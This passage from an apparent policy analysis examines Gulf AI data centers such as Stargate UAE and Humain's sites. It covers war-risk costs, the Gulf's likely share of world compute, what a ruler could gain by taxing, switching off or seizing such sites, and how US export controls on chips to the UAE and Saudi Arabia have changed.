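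Phillips-Robins and colleagues tried to put a price on the war with two scenarios, which they call highly uncertain:

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to construction | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in costs other than computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
| UAE's returns compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

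In the prolonged war, the UAE falls from first to sixth of the ten countries. An 18-month delay alone would leave it fourth, so insurance and construction costs also matter. At Epoch's price for Stargate UAE, a 100 MW site costs about $3.8 billion, and a 1% insurance premium would be $38 million a year.

The insurance assumption may be too mild. The paper cites an estimate that the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold to $5 million after the fighting began. That is 5% of the insured sum, five times the rate in the worse scenario. Insurers also reduced how much they would cover. A site with revenue of nearly $200 million a month could afford even this rate for a while, but lenders may refuse to finance a building that nobody will fully insure.

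So far, the delay has been closer to what we would expect from a short war than from a long one. The partners had aimed to open the first 200 MW in the third quarter of 2026, and Khazna finished the buildings in December. That is a good result given that the war disrupted Jebel Ali and Fujairah, two of the country's main ports. But the buildings were already partly complete when the war started. The next phase will be a better test, because investors and engineers will be committing to it knowing about the attacks.

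*Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026), a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, gives a more hopeful assessment. It began in late February as a broadly optimistic view of Gulf AI, and the later title shows that the war did not overturn that view. The Gulf states still have the advantages of money and energy, although they have less of both than the announcements imply.

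### Money, electricity and a likelier total

Saudi Arabia's main problem is paying for its plans. At Epoch's cost per megawatt, Humain's 3 GW would require about $114 billion. Aramco is contributing $2.6 billion in cash this year, and the two infrastructure loans total $0.7 billion. Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026) reports that Humain also wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund from local and foreign investors and plans to sell shares to the public, and it links these plans to the kingdom's efforts to restrain spending. The cash, the loans and the fund together would pay for about 150 MW. Tenants who bring their own chips would lower the bill a great deal, since computing equipment makes up most of it, and Humain could borrow more, but the funding identified so far is still far short of what the goal requires.

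The schedule has slipped too. In February 2025, the developer DataVolt agreed to build a first phase of 1.5 GW at Oxagon by 2028. Construction has begun, but MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the partners now expect the first 100 MW in 2028, one-fifteenth of the original plan for that year, and that 1.5 GW has become the target for the whole campus.

Electricity limits both countries. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full Emirati plan could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now. Saudi Arabia's grid has enough generation for the 2030 target, but IT Business Net puts the wait for large transformers at two to four years. Because of that wait, the Saudi decision to finance the grid first is sensible.

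Chip supply could hold back the UAE as well. Epoch cites reported export agreements that would let G42 or Oracle acquire about 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. At two kilowatts each, a year's chips would use only 200 MW, so the first gigawatt would take five years to fill. Washington eased the rules in July 2026, which may have removed this limit.

A cautious estimate for 2030 might include the full Stargate UAE, one further gigawatt in the UAE and the Ajman site, plus two Saudi projects: the 360 MW phase at Oxagon and a 250 MW data center contract that Humain's builder, Al Moammar Information Systems, already holds. Together these come to about 2.7 GW. That would be 2.7% of the world total if the total were 100 GW and 0.9% if it were 300 GW, so a share of roughly 1–3% seems more likely than the 8.5% that the announcements could produce. Whether a share that small would still give a ruler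 leverage depends on what he could do with the compute.

The estimate could prove too low if the United States runs short of power or local opposition stops its data centers. American companies would then send more of their chips abroad, and the Gulf states could finish more of their planned data centers while the world's total compute grew more slowly. The Gulf's share would be near 8.5% only if the Gulf built more and the world total also grew more slowly.

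## What a ruler could do with AI data centers on home soil

A ruler with 1–3% of the world's AI compute on his territory cannot necessarily use it, because a data center can be in one country, owned by a company from a second, and run day to day from a third.

### Territory, ownership and operation

A government that controls the territory can send police to a site, change the laws that apply there and cut off the electricity. An owner can sell the buildings or the chips, or refuse to renew a lease. The operator holds the passwords, so it decides which programs run, who gets an account and when to install new software.

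| | Stargate UAE | Sites Humain runs itself | Sites Humain leases out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Emirati state | Saudi state | Saudi state |
| Buildings | Probably G42 | Humain | Humain and its partners |
| Chips | Owner not public | Humain | Humain or the tenant |
| Daily operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Humain | Usually the tenant |

IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE project* (2025) reported that G42 would pay for the buildings in Abu Dhabi. A company that pays for a building usually owns it, though the partners have not confirmed that G42 will. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, so the Emirati leadership very probably has the buildings as well as the territory, but it relies on OpenAI and Oracle to run the machines.

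At the sites Humain runs itself, the Saudi state has everything listed in the table. Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, so if he wanted the interior ministry to use those chips, he could raise it at the next board meeting and would not have to seize anything.

### The reported fifth for G42

G42 is also due to get chips of its own. In May 2025, Reuters, citing two anonymous sources, reported a draft deal to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with 20% going to G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle (Malay Mail, 2025). Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported the same split, also from unnamed people, who warned that the terms could change (Fortune, 2025). SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, presented the split as settled and added that G42 would use its share for its own cloud and data centers.

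These accounts appeared within days of each other and may come from the same officials. They are decent evidence of what negotiators were discussing in May 2025 but weak evidence of what anyone signed.

The best-documented figure is smaller, at the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. That was G42's half of the chips Washington authorized in November 2025, subject to security and reporting requirements, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). It is about a third of the 100,000 a year in the draft deal and comes to just under 90,000 H100-equivalents. Fortune reported that G42 could have bought between 1 million and 1.5 million H100-equivalents over the life of that deal. The upper figure would match Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2.

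G42's share of the chips, even if reliably known, would not be an upper limit on Emirati use, because the split only describes who buys the chips. An Emirati ministry can also rent time on Microsoft's or Oracle's chips.

### Buying and renting capacity

A ruler can benefit from a data center most easily by becoming a customer. OpenAI expects the UAE to use its tools in government, energy, healthcare, education and transportation. Since July 2026, approved Emirati government agencies have also been able to receive advanced chips without an individual American license.

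What a customer can do with the chips depends on who operates them. OpenAI could close the account of a police force that used its models to monitor the population, but if G42 operated the chips, no foreign company could cut the police off. American reporting rules might still reveal the arrangement.

Local chips appeal to the armed forces mainly because they protect against a shutdown like the one that hit Anthropic's two best models in June 2026. An army that runs a downloaded model on its own chips avoids that risk, although its model will usually be somewhat worse.

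### Taxing and regulating the operators

A gigawatt of capacity would earn nearly $2 billion a month at the Carnegie paper's revenue figure for a new 100 MW site. A 10% levy on that revenue would give the host about $2.4 billion a year at first, and less as the chips aged.

The power to regulate AI may be worth more to a ruler than the money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the countries where models are trained and run to have a substantial say over which safety tests the models must pass, what values they contain and which uses are allowed. The UAE could use that power to forbid chatbots from criticizing the ruling families, which makes it less attractive there than in a country like Canada.

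Officials can also use electricity to put pressure on companies less openly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the Emirati government can direct its state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority, which helps explain why construction there is fast. Officials can use the same authority to move a company to the back of the queue without announcing it.

In an absolute monarchy, regulation can also become confiscation unusually easily. A ruler could decree that operators keep their records in the country and open them to the intelligence service. Even if an American company's contract forbade this, no Emirati court could overrule the decree. The company could threaten to leave and take its computing equipment, which makes up about 80% of the cost of a data center, but the equipment would have to pass through the host's ports.

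The main restraint on the ruler is the need to win future contracts. Four of the five gigawatts planned for the UAE are still unbuilt, and imposing a harsh decree on the first buildings would deter tenants for the rest.

### Threatening to switch the machines off

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give its host leverage like OPEC's. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states, can raise the world oil price by cutting production.

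The history of oil supports the view that withholding a small share of supply can have a large effect. In late 1973, Arab producers cut about 7% of the world's output, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Compute is even more vulnerable than oil in one respect, because importing countries keep emergency reserves of oil but nobody can store computing time.

However, the world's oil production grows slowly, while its AI compute is growing extremely fast. If a share *s* of the world total disappears and the rest grows by a factor of *g* each year, the total returns to its old level after

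t = −ln(1 − s) ÷ ln g years.

The table uses two growth rates from the forecasts above. One is the current rate of 2.2-fold a year, and the other is an increase of one-third a year, which would bring the world to 100 GW in 2030.

| Share lost | Growth of 2.2-fold a year | Growth of a third a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 13 days |
| 3% | 14 days | 39 days |
| 8.5% | 41 days | 113 days |

Recent growth in chip sales is closer to the faster rate. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, losing all the AI computing power the Gulf is likely to have in 2030 would set the world back by about two weeks or less.

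A customer who lost a data center could wait longer than that, because the new chips already have buyers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply it only 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain, but it suggests that few good chips stand idle. To replace a lost gigawatt, OpenAI would have to outbid other customers. It probably could, since top labs do not use much of the world's AI compute, according to another Epoch AI analysis. Everyone who rents chips would then share the cost through higher prices.

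Moving the work is the easier part, and may take only hours if the operator has free chips elsewhere. Most of the replacement chips would be in the United States, because 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone there, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Customers who must keep their data inside the UAE would be least able to move, and many of them are the ruler's own ministries, hospitals and banks.

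The lasting disruption Reuters described after Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers was regional. The strikes were a crude test, but the result fits the view that an outage in the Gulf would hurt neighboring countries much more than the rest of the world.

A shutdown would also cost the ruler more than an oil cut would, because unsold oil can be sold later, possibly at a better price, while idle computing time can't be recovered. At Humain's own sites, the Saudi state would bear the whole loss. At Stargate UAE, most of it would probably fall on the companies that own or rent the chips, and Abu Dhabi would lose mainly rent and electricity payments. A threat to shut down is therefore somewhat more believable from Abu Dhabi than from Riyadh.

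A share of 1–3% is too small for the comparison with OPEC to hold for the world market. A ruler would have more leverage over a single company. If OpenAI had a tenth of its capacity in Abu Dhabi, it would take seriously an official's mention of possible grid maintenance during a contract dispute. The ruler would also have more leverage in a war or a close race between states, when losing two weeks might matter. In either case, he gains more from hinting at a shutdown than from carrying one out, because he gives up almost nothing by hinting and can deny it.

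### A day, a month and a year after a seizure

Suppose the Emirati state broke with Washington and took over the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. No government has taken over a large AI data center, so this scenario is based on how such sites work.

After a day, the ruler would have the buildings, the power supply and about 100,000 chips, but very little AI. OpenAI and Oracle would cut their remote connections and send their customers' work elsewhere. Their employees would stop working, whether or not they could leave the country. Cooling would be his easiest problem, because the electricity is Emirati and Khazna's engineers know the plant their company built.

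The model weights would be the most valuable thing on the site. The weights have to be in a data center for the model to run there, so the building might hold encrypted copies. Operators design their security so that someone who has the machine still can't get the model. Aschenbrenner doubts this would stop a determined state with physical access. OpenAI reviews each model before deploying it at a foreign site, though, so its best one might never have been sent to Abu Dhabi.

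After a month, the ruler might have part of the site working again, if the machines accepted new software from someone other than their operator. The operator and Nvidia have strong reasons to prevent that. G42 runs Nvidia clusters of its own, and the team behind K2-Horizon has trained a large model on one, so Abu Dhabi has some engineers with the necessary skills. They could run open-weight models for the government, the army and any foreign customer willing to rent from a seized data center. Parts would begin to run short, because chips, cables, pumps and power supplies fail constantly in a cluster this size. Without deliveries, the engineers would have to strip some racks to repair others.

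The team could also try to train a model. The full site could match K2-Horizon's training compute in less than a day, so a three-month run could use at least 90 times as much, which is more than ten times the estimated compute for GPT-4. The run would need most of the chips and the fast links between them to keep working together, which is much harder than keeping separate racks in service. Amodei's view is that a host could run frontier AI but not advance it. He would probably be right about the team's first attempt, but the team might advance it by the third.

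After a year, the site would have fewer working chips and matter less. Nvidia would have provided no repairs or software updates, and newer models might not run well on the old software. If the world's capacity kept growing 2.2-fold a year, the site's share would have fallen by more than half even if every chip still worked. The seizure would also have ended American deliveries to the rest of the country, including those for the gigawatts not yet built. The ruler would be left with tens of thousands of aging chips and free access to whatever models others published.

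### Open models on chips without an owner's weights

Nvidia's chips are general-purpose machines for multiplying and adding very large sets of numbers, so they can run models from either OpenAI or Chinese developers. A ruler who had the chips but not OpenAI's weights could run an open-weight model with ordinary serving software.

In spring 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch's general index of AI ability, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That gap had widened slightly since October 2025. It averaged 8 points in the spring and may have grown since, because in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, 5 points above the previous record. In hacking, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

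These lags also limit the value of stolen weights. If a ruler obtained the best closed model but none of its later versions, free models would catch up with it in four to seven months, assuming developers kept publishing them at the present pace. The danger of theft from a Gulf data center therefore depends on what the thief could do with about half a year's advantage. Aschenbrenner considers such a lead important because he expects a race in which a few months decide the outcome.

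A model half a year behind the frontier is still very capable. Bogaart and colleagues report that in an offline test, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. It did not succeed against Chrome.

### How many AI agents 200 MW or a gigawatt could run

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts each continuously running session as one agent.

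The number of agents a site can run depends heavily on its chips. In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A unit of compute could therefore run, on average, about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. Because this is a growth rate, calculating a number of agents also requires a figure for a particular chip.

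The May study by Epoch AI makes that possible. It modeled 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, which is all that had been sold by the end of 2025, running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. It then adjusted the results to match real tests. The estimate below takes over its settings and adds a few assumptions:

- Each chip needs 2 kW, including its share of the site's other equipment.
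- All the chips work, day and night, and none of them trains models.
- Every agent writes at least 35 tokens a second.
- For each 1,000 tokens it writes, an agent first reads either 25,000 tokens (a shorter task) or 128,000 (a long one).
- The chips reprocess all of that text each time.

For shorter tasks, Epoch's chips could together write 6 billion tokens a second, so

6 billion ÷ 3.4 million chips ÷ 35 tokens a second ≈ 50 agents per chip.

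For long tasks, the total is only 500 million tokens a second, or about 4 agents per chip.

| | Chips | Agents on long tasks | Agents on shorter tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's approved chips, about 70 MW | 35,000 | 150,000 | 1.8 million |
| First part of Stargate UAE, 200 MW | 100,000 | 420,000 | 5 million |
| Full Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 500,000 | 2.1 million | 25 million |

Multiplying these results by 4.6 to bring them up to date would be a mistake, because that growth includes the sale of more chips, and the first buildings will hold GB300s, which the model already covers. Later buildings will probably have newer chips, so the figures for a gigawatt may be too low.

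The estimate is also cautious because it assumes that systems reprocess text each time an agent returns to it. Agents usually return to the same documents and computer code many times, and serving systems can store earlier work and reuse it, as SemiAnalysis explains in its account of agent tests. However, real sites lose some output to repairs and quiet hours. At Humain's 3.1 kW per chip, all the numbers would be about a third lower.

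The choice of model matters more than any of this. Li and Bye estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model. With the most capable models, the same chips would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job, that amounts to 33 million to 167 million agents, or roughly a fiftieth to a tenth as many. At the same ratio, 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could run about 90,000 to 440,000 agents on shorter tasks with the most capable models, instead of 5 million with a more efficient model.

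### What they would add to a small state

By the same conversion, 2.1 million agents on long tasks would work as many hours as about 9 million full-time employees. For comparison, the UAE has roughly 11 million residents. But hours are a poor measure of work when the agents cannot do everything a person can. Epoch AI earlier estimated that a company like OpenAI could deploy about 7 million human-equivalent "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million, but only for tasks AI could already do.

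An intelligence service would gain the most, and it would need few chips. Suppose an AI model read 25,000 tokens of messages (about 19,000 words) from every resident of the UAE each day and wrote a summary of up to 1,000 tokens on each person. The model would write up to 11 billion tokens a day, or 127,000 a second. At the rate for shorter tasks, 72 chips could do this, the number in one standard Nvidia rack. Audio and video would require many more chips, and the service would also have to collect the messages and have officers check the results. Still, canceling the gigawatt campuses would do almost nothing to prevent this kind of surveillance, because a government could run it on hardware that fits in an ordinary server room.

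An army could use AI agents to plan supplies, translate intercepted messages, write software for drones, and search for weaknesses in its own and its enemies' computers. The UAE would gain more from this than a country with a large pool of officers and engineers, because it has only about 1.2 million citizens to draw on. But agents do not replace pilots or interceptors, and the war with Iran was fought largely with missiles and drones. Moving military planning into a few large data centers would also give enemies better targets.

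The economic gain from hosting is easy to exaggerate. An Emirati bank can already rent agents that run in Texas, and for most office work they would serve it as well as agents running locally. Local data centers add rent, tax, some skilled jobs and a supply of agents that foreigners would find harder to interrupt. The agents would raise output only if Emirati companies had useful work for them. Li and Bye are unsure whether demand will grow fast enough to use all the agents that the chips now on order could run.

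A gigawatt of data center capacity would matter most for work that many agents can do in parallel, such as testing software, designing drugs or running research projects. If AI research becomes this kind of work, a state with a million capable agents would have a large advantage over one with a single rack of servers. For now, the state would also need problems worth giving the agents and people able to judge the answers.

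### The routes that need no broken promise

A ruler would break the agreements behind Stargate UAE by seizing it or by switching it off to punish a tenant, but not by hinting that the power might fail. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could lawfully impose taxes and new regulations, although these could violate a contract that fixed the terms in advance.

A ruler could buy or rent capacity without changing the law. G42 and Humain are allowed to own advanced chips, American companies want the two governments as customers, and open-weight models are free to download. He could use these to get AI systems for surveillance, military analysis and hacking while keeping to the published terms on ownership, operation and the diversion of chips. Promises not to expropriate would not stop him, because he would be using machines that his own companies had bought or that he had rented. Only a condition on what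 the machines are used for would restrict him, and someone would have to be able to check compliance inside a ministry.

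## What the export conditions say and how they have changed

A condition on how a Gulf government uses its AI chips would most likely have to come from the United States, because American export law still applies to the chips after they leave the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues the licenses. Since October 2023, it has changed the terms for the Gulf about every six months, loosening them more often than tightening them.

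### A license requirement, then a ceiling that never applied

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, to keep them from China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement to many other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In practice, the rule stopped shipments of Nvidia's best chips to both countries, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations. American officials feared that the chips would end up in China, because the two states had built close ties with Chinese technology firms. Large projects in the Gulf stalled, and Chinese companies offered the governments AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

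In October 2024, BIS opened a quicker route for data centers. Operators it certified could receive chips under a general authorization, without a separate license for each order. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure". The assurance covered protection of the chips, not the host government's own use of them.

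The Biden administration issued its strictest terms a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere and limited how many most countries could import. It also put the weights of some advanced closed models under export control. For a country like the UAE, the general ceiling was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, although companies with a special security approval could exceed it. The 500,000 chips a year in the draft deal of May 2025 would have equaled about 1.3 million H100s, or about 25 times that ceiling each year.

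Exporters never had to comply with the ceiling. The deadline for most of the rule was May 15, 2025, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the framework. On May 15, Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of the campus. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had given the reasoning after meeting Sheikh Tahnoon that spring. According to Fortune, he wrote that American companies still had the best technology but were "no longer the only game in town", and that the country with the fastest-growing group of partners would win.

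BIS promised to replace the framework, but in July 2026 the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to do so. BIS had left the worldwide license requirement in the regulations and told exporters where it would continue to enforce it. Those places included the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so the end of the framework removed the ceiling, but exporters still needed licenses to ship the chips there.

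### The 2025 agreement and the first approvals

In the May 2025 agreement, the UAE promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion and ensure controlled access to technology", according to the White House statement quoted by The Cipher Brief. Some Senate Democrats wrote to the secretaries of commerce and state asking for more scrutiny of the Gulf deals. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted in May that the administration had not disclosed crucial terms, and perhaps had not settled them, which left the senators little to examine.

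In November 2025, Commerce allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each, far fewer than either had wanted. G42's share alone was still equivalent to nearly 90,000 H100s, well above the old ceiling for the whole UAE. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that Commerce approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. Commerce also attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without publishing the details. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

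G42 agreed to let the US government monitor its computing clusters in the UAE. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that the company was building a "common operating picture" of the clusters, which American officials could use to confirm that nobody was gaining access to them in breach of export rules. Helberg called the system "unprecedented", according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

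This is the closest thing so far to an outside check on what happens inside an Emirati data center, but officials will use it to look for breaches of export law, not abuses against the population.

### The rule of July 10, 2026

American export rules sort countries into lettered groups. The UAE had been in groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4). In July 2026, BIS moved it from both groups to A:5, which includes many of the closest US allies.

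The UAE's promotion came with a restriction that other countries in its new group do not have. A company in Germany can receive advanced AI chips without a license because the country is a trusted destination. For a company in the UAE to do so, the recipient and every end user must also be on an approved-entity list, which BIS created in the same rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's guide for exporters, stresses that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the country.

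The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and a range of sensitive items, such as some military equipment and satellites. Approved recipients can import the sensitive items under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | Strategic Trade Authorization | End date |
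|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces | No license | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No license | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No license | Yes | None |
| Anyone else, including other state-owned companies and government contractors | License needed | No | |

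BIS did not limit how many chips anyone on the list can import. The armed forces' permission has no end date, but G42, which has American investors and has accepted American monitoring, has to earn its permission again within nine months. If G42 lost its place in April, Emirati ministries could still import chips in their own names. They would probably have to run the machines themselves or hire a listed American company, because the government's approval does not cover its contractors.

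Any other company can apply to BIS to join the list. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. They judge each case by American national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its record of doing so. All three officials answer to the president, and the procedure gives Congress no part in the decision.

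BIS expects to receive about 50 fewer license applications a year for all the goods involved, and estimates the savings in paperwork at $950. But each application also gave an American official a chance to ask who wanted the goods and why.

### The controls that remain

Unlisted companies still need a license for advanced chips, as does MGX, the Emirati investment fund. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX, but Morgan Lewis notes that the binding text does not include this statement.

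A place on the list also gives no exemption from part 744 of the export regulations, which requires licenses for certain uses, such as work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and for sales to certain buyers, including those on US government blacklists. The July rule loosened part 744 in one respect, by lifting restrictions on support for Emirati missile and drone programs.

In November 2026, BIS added a control on use. A data center now needs a license for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In August, Just Security had warned that the UAE rule removed the limits on remote Chinese access, because BIS had written those limits into licenses that the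 Emirati buyers no longer needed. The new control probably closes much of that gap, since approval under the July rule does not override controls on use. The control does not address customers in the UAE itself.

BIS can also rewrite the list at any time. Export rules are exempt from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments, so the July rule took effect on the day of its announcement, four days before its formal publication. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the November rule also skipped much of the normal process. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described that rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The terms for a data center in Abu Dhabi can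 therefore change when influence shifts within an administration, as well as after an election.

### What it would take for G42 to become American

BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that G42 and Core42 must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. Under the binding text, however, their approval simply expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS did not define "U.S. company", which could refer to the place of registration, the location of the head office or the nationality of the owners.

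Press reports suggest that G42 may move toward majority American ownership. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that the company will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security. Five days after the rule took effect, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to Americans. By September, G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake and were also considering a new company based in the United States, TNW wrote, citing Bloomberg. They had not made a final decision, and G42 declined to comment.

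A holding company in Delaware could meet a loose definition while the same Emirati shareholders kept their votes and Sheikh Tahnoon remained chairman. A genuine majority sale would let American owners replace the managers and put the parent company within reach of American courts. Even then, the new owners would face the same pressure from the host state as any other foreign company in Abu Dhabi.

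It is also hard to see who would buy a controlling stake. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares, but the national security adviser chairs the company, so a sale of control would attract scrutiny in both capitals. Even Amazon and OpenAI stay on the list only as long as BIS wants them there, so TNW goes too far when it argues that American ownership would turn a license into "a property right".

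BIS can move the deadline by issuing a notice, so it holds only if the administration wants it to. The deadline still gives Washington some leverage, because G42 is planning for gigawatts of capacity and lenders will want to know whether it can buy chips after April.

### No published limit on the rulers' own use

None of the published American terms restricts how the Emirati or Saudi government may use AI on its own population. The May 2025 agreement covers diversion, access, investment and security rules. Commerce described the November 2025 requirements as covering security and reporting. Those requirements may also include undisclosed limits on use, but BIS has since stopped requiring a license from the Emirati buyer.

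In the July rule, BIS approved the recipients and left them to decide almost entirely how to use the chips. The approval covers government agencies in general, with no exception for the police or intelligence services. Part 744 would still apply if an agency wanted the chips for a nuclear weapons program, but it would not stop a ministry from using them to find out who wrote anonymous criticism.

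The rule may even have removed a check. Strategic Trade Authorization covers some goods that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons, and officials normally consider the buyer's human rights record before they license such goods. Emirati agencies can now import the eligible goods without that review. The secretary of commerce could still treat repression as a foreign policy concern when a new company applies for the list, but he does not have to, and the government agencies are already on the list.

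This gap stems from the purpose of US chip controls in general, not from an oversight in the Gulf deals. Washington designed the controls to keep a technology away from rivals, above all China, and they have never been a code of conduct for friendly governments. Citing the export conditions as a safeguard against unaccountable rulers therefore mistakes their purpose. The published limits on domestic surveillance come from companies such as OpenAI.

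### Saudi Arabia's position

The UAE rule changed nothing for Saudi Arabia, which remains in group D:4 and has no approved-entity list. The Saudi government and Humain therefore need a license for advanced chips. In the November rule, BIS wrote the license requirement for that group back into the regulations. Until then, the requirement had rested partly on enforcement guidance.

Humain's known approval covers about 6% of the 600,000 chips it hopes to buy. It had received some of the chips by December 2025, and government services were reportedly using the new hardware. The expanded Nvidia deal that The National reported in October 2026 would need either another license or enough unused allowance under the first one.

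As a result, Washington now has more control over Saudi purchases than over Emirati ones. This happens to match the risk, which is greater in Saudi Arabia because Humain owns and runs some of its own sites, while American companies operate Stargate UAE. But the difference may not last. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to demand the same treatment as the UAE, and Morgan Lewis thinks Washington will use the Emirati rule as a template for other partners.

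A similar condition for Saudi Arabia would be awkward to write because the Saudi state controls Humain, whereas G42 can look for American buyers. Requiring Humain to become an American company would make the kingdom give up the main company it uses to pursue AI, but if BIS dropped the requirement, G42 could fairly ask why it had to comply.

### Reward for an ally, or a political favor

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the Commerce Department's reasons in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and the UAE had supported the 2026 war against Iran, which the United States calls Operation Epic Fury. The UAE had also committed to prevent the diversion of American technology and to match its domestic AI investments with investments in the United States. In the rule itself, BIS added that the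 UAE leads its region in export controls and that an American export control officer works there with local authorities. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, Reuters, 2026) also mentions the new revenue for American technology companies.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the decision "corrupt". She pointed to the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, in which a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought a 49% stake. MGX had also brought World Liberty's new digital currency a great deal of business by using it for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Citing the president's financial disclosure, Warren said Trump had made $263 million in connection with the stake. She and other Democrats called for hearings.

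CNBC's report, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), found no evidence in the rule that these dealings had influenced the Commerce Department. This is only mildly reassuring, because officials would be unlikely to record such influence in a regulation. When Democrats raised the World Liberty purchase in February, Helberg denied that there had been a favor, saying that Washington wanted to export AI chips anyway and that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. So far, the case for corruption rests on the size and timing of the payments.

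The criticism that Washington asked for little is better supported. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concession on China or Russia, apart from the promise about G42's ownership. Two of its writers also built the cost model in the Carnegie paper on a democratic coalition, so the article is not an independent source. The article's description of "near-unfettered access" fits the Emirati government and, until April, G42, but not other Emirati companies. The UAE had also made real concessions earlier, when G42 removed its Huawei equipment and accepted American monitoring.

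The two sides disagree more about the motive for the rule than about the facts. Commerce openly presents the rule as partly a reward for help in a war, which is a political reason, even if a respectable one. Only its claim about Emirati export controls bears on whether the chips will be safe, and the evidence for that claim in the rule is a general description, without figures on inspections or diverted goods. Neither side argues that the UAE earned its new status by limiting its own use of AI.

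Nobody has shown that the UAE broke the November 2025 conditions. Washington stopped imposing them on new shipments after eight months, and it had earlier abandoned the import ceiling four months after announcing it. It relaxed the terms before the UAE's ruler had much opportunity to break them, although debates about the campuses tend to focus on whether a ruler will keep his commitments. The record covers only three years, and most of the loosening took place under one president, so another administration might keep its conditions for longer.

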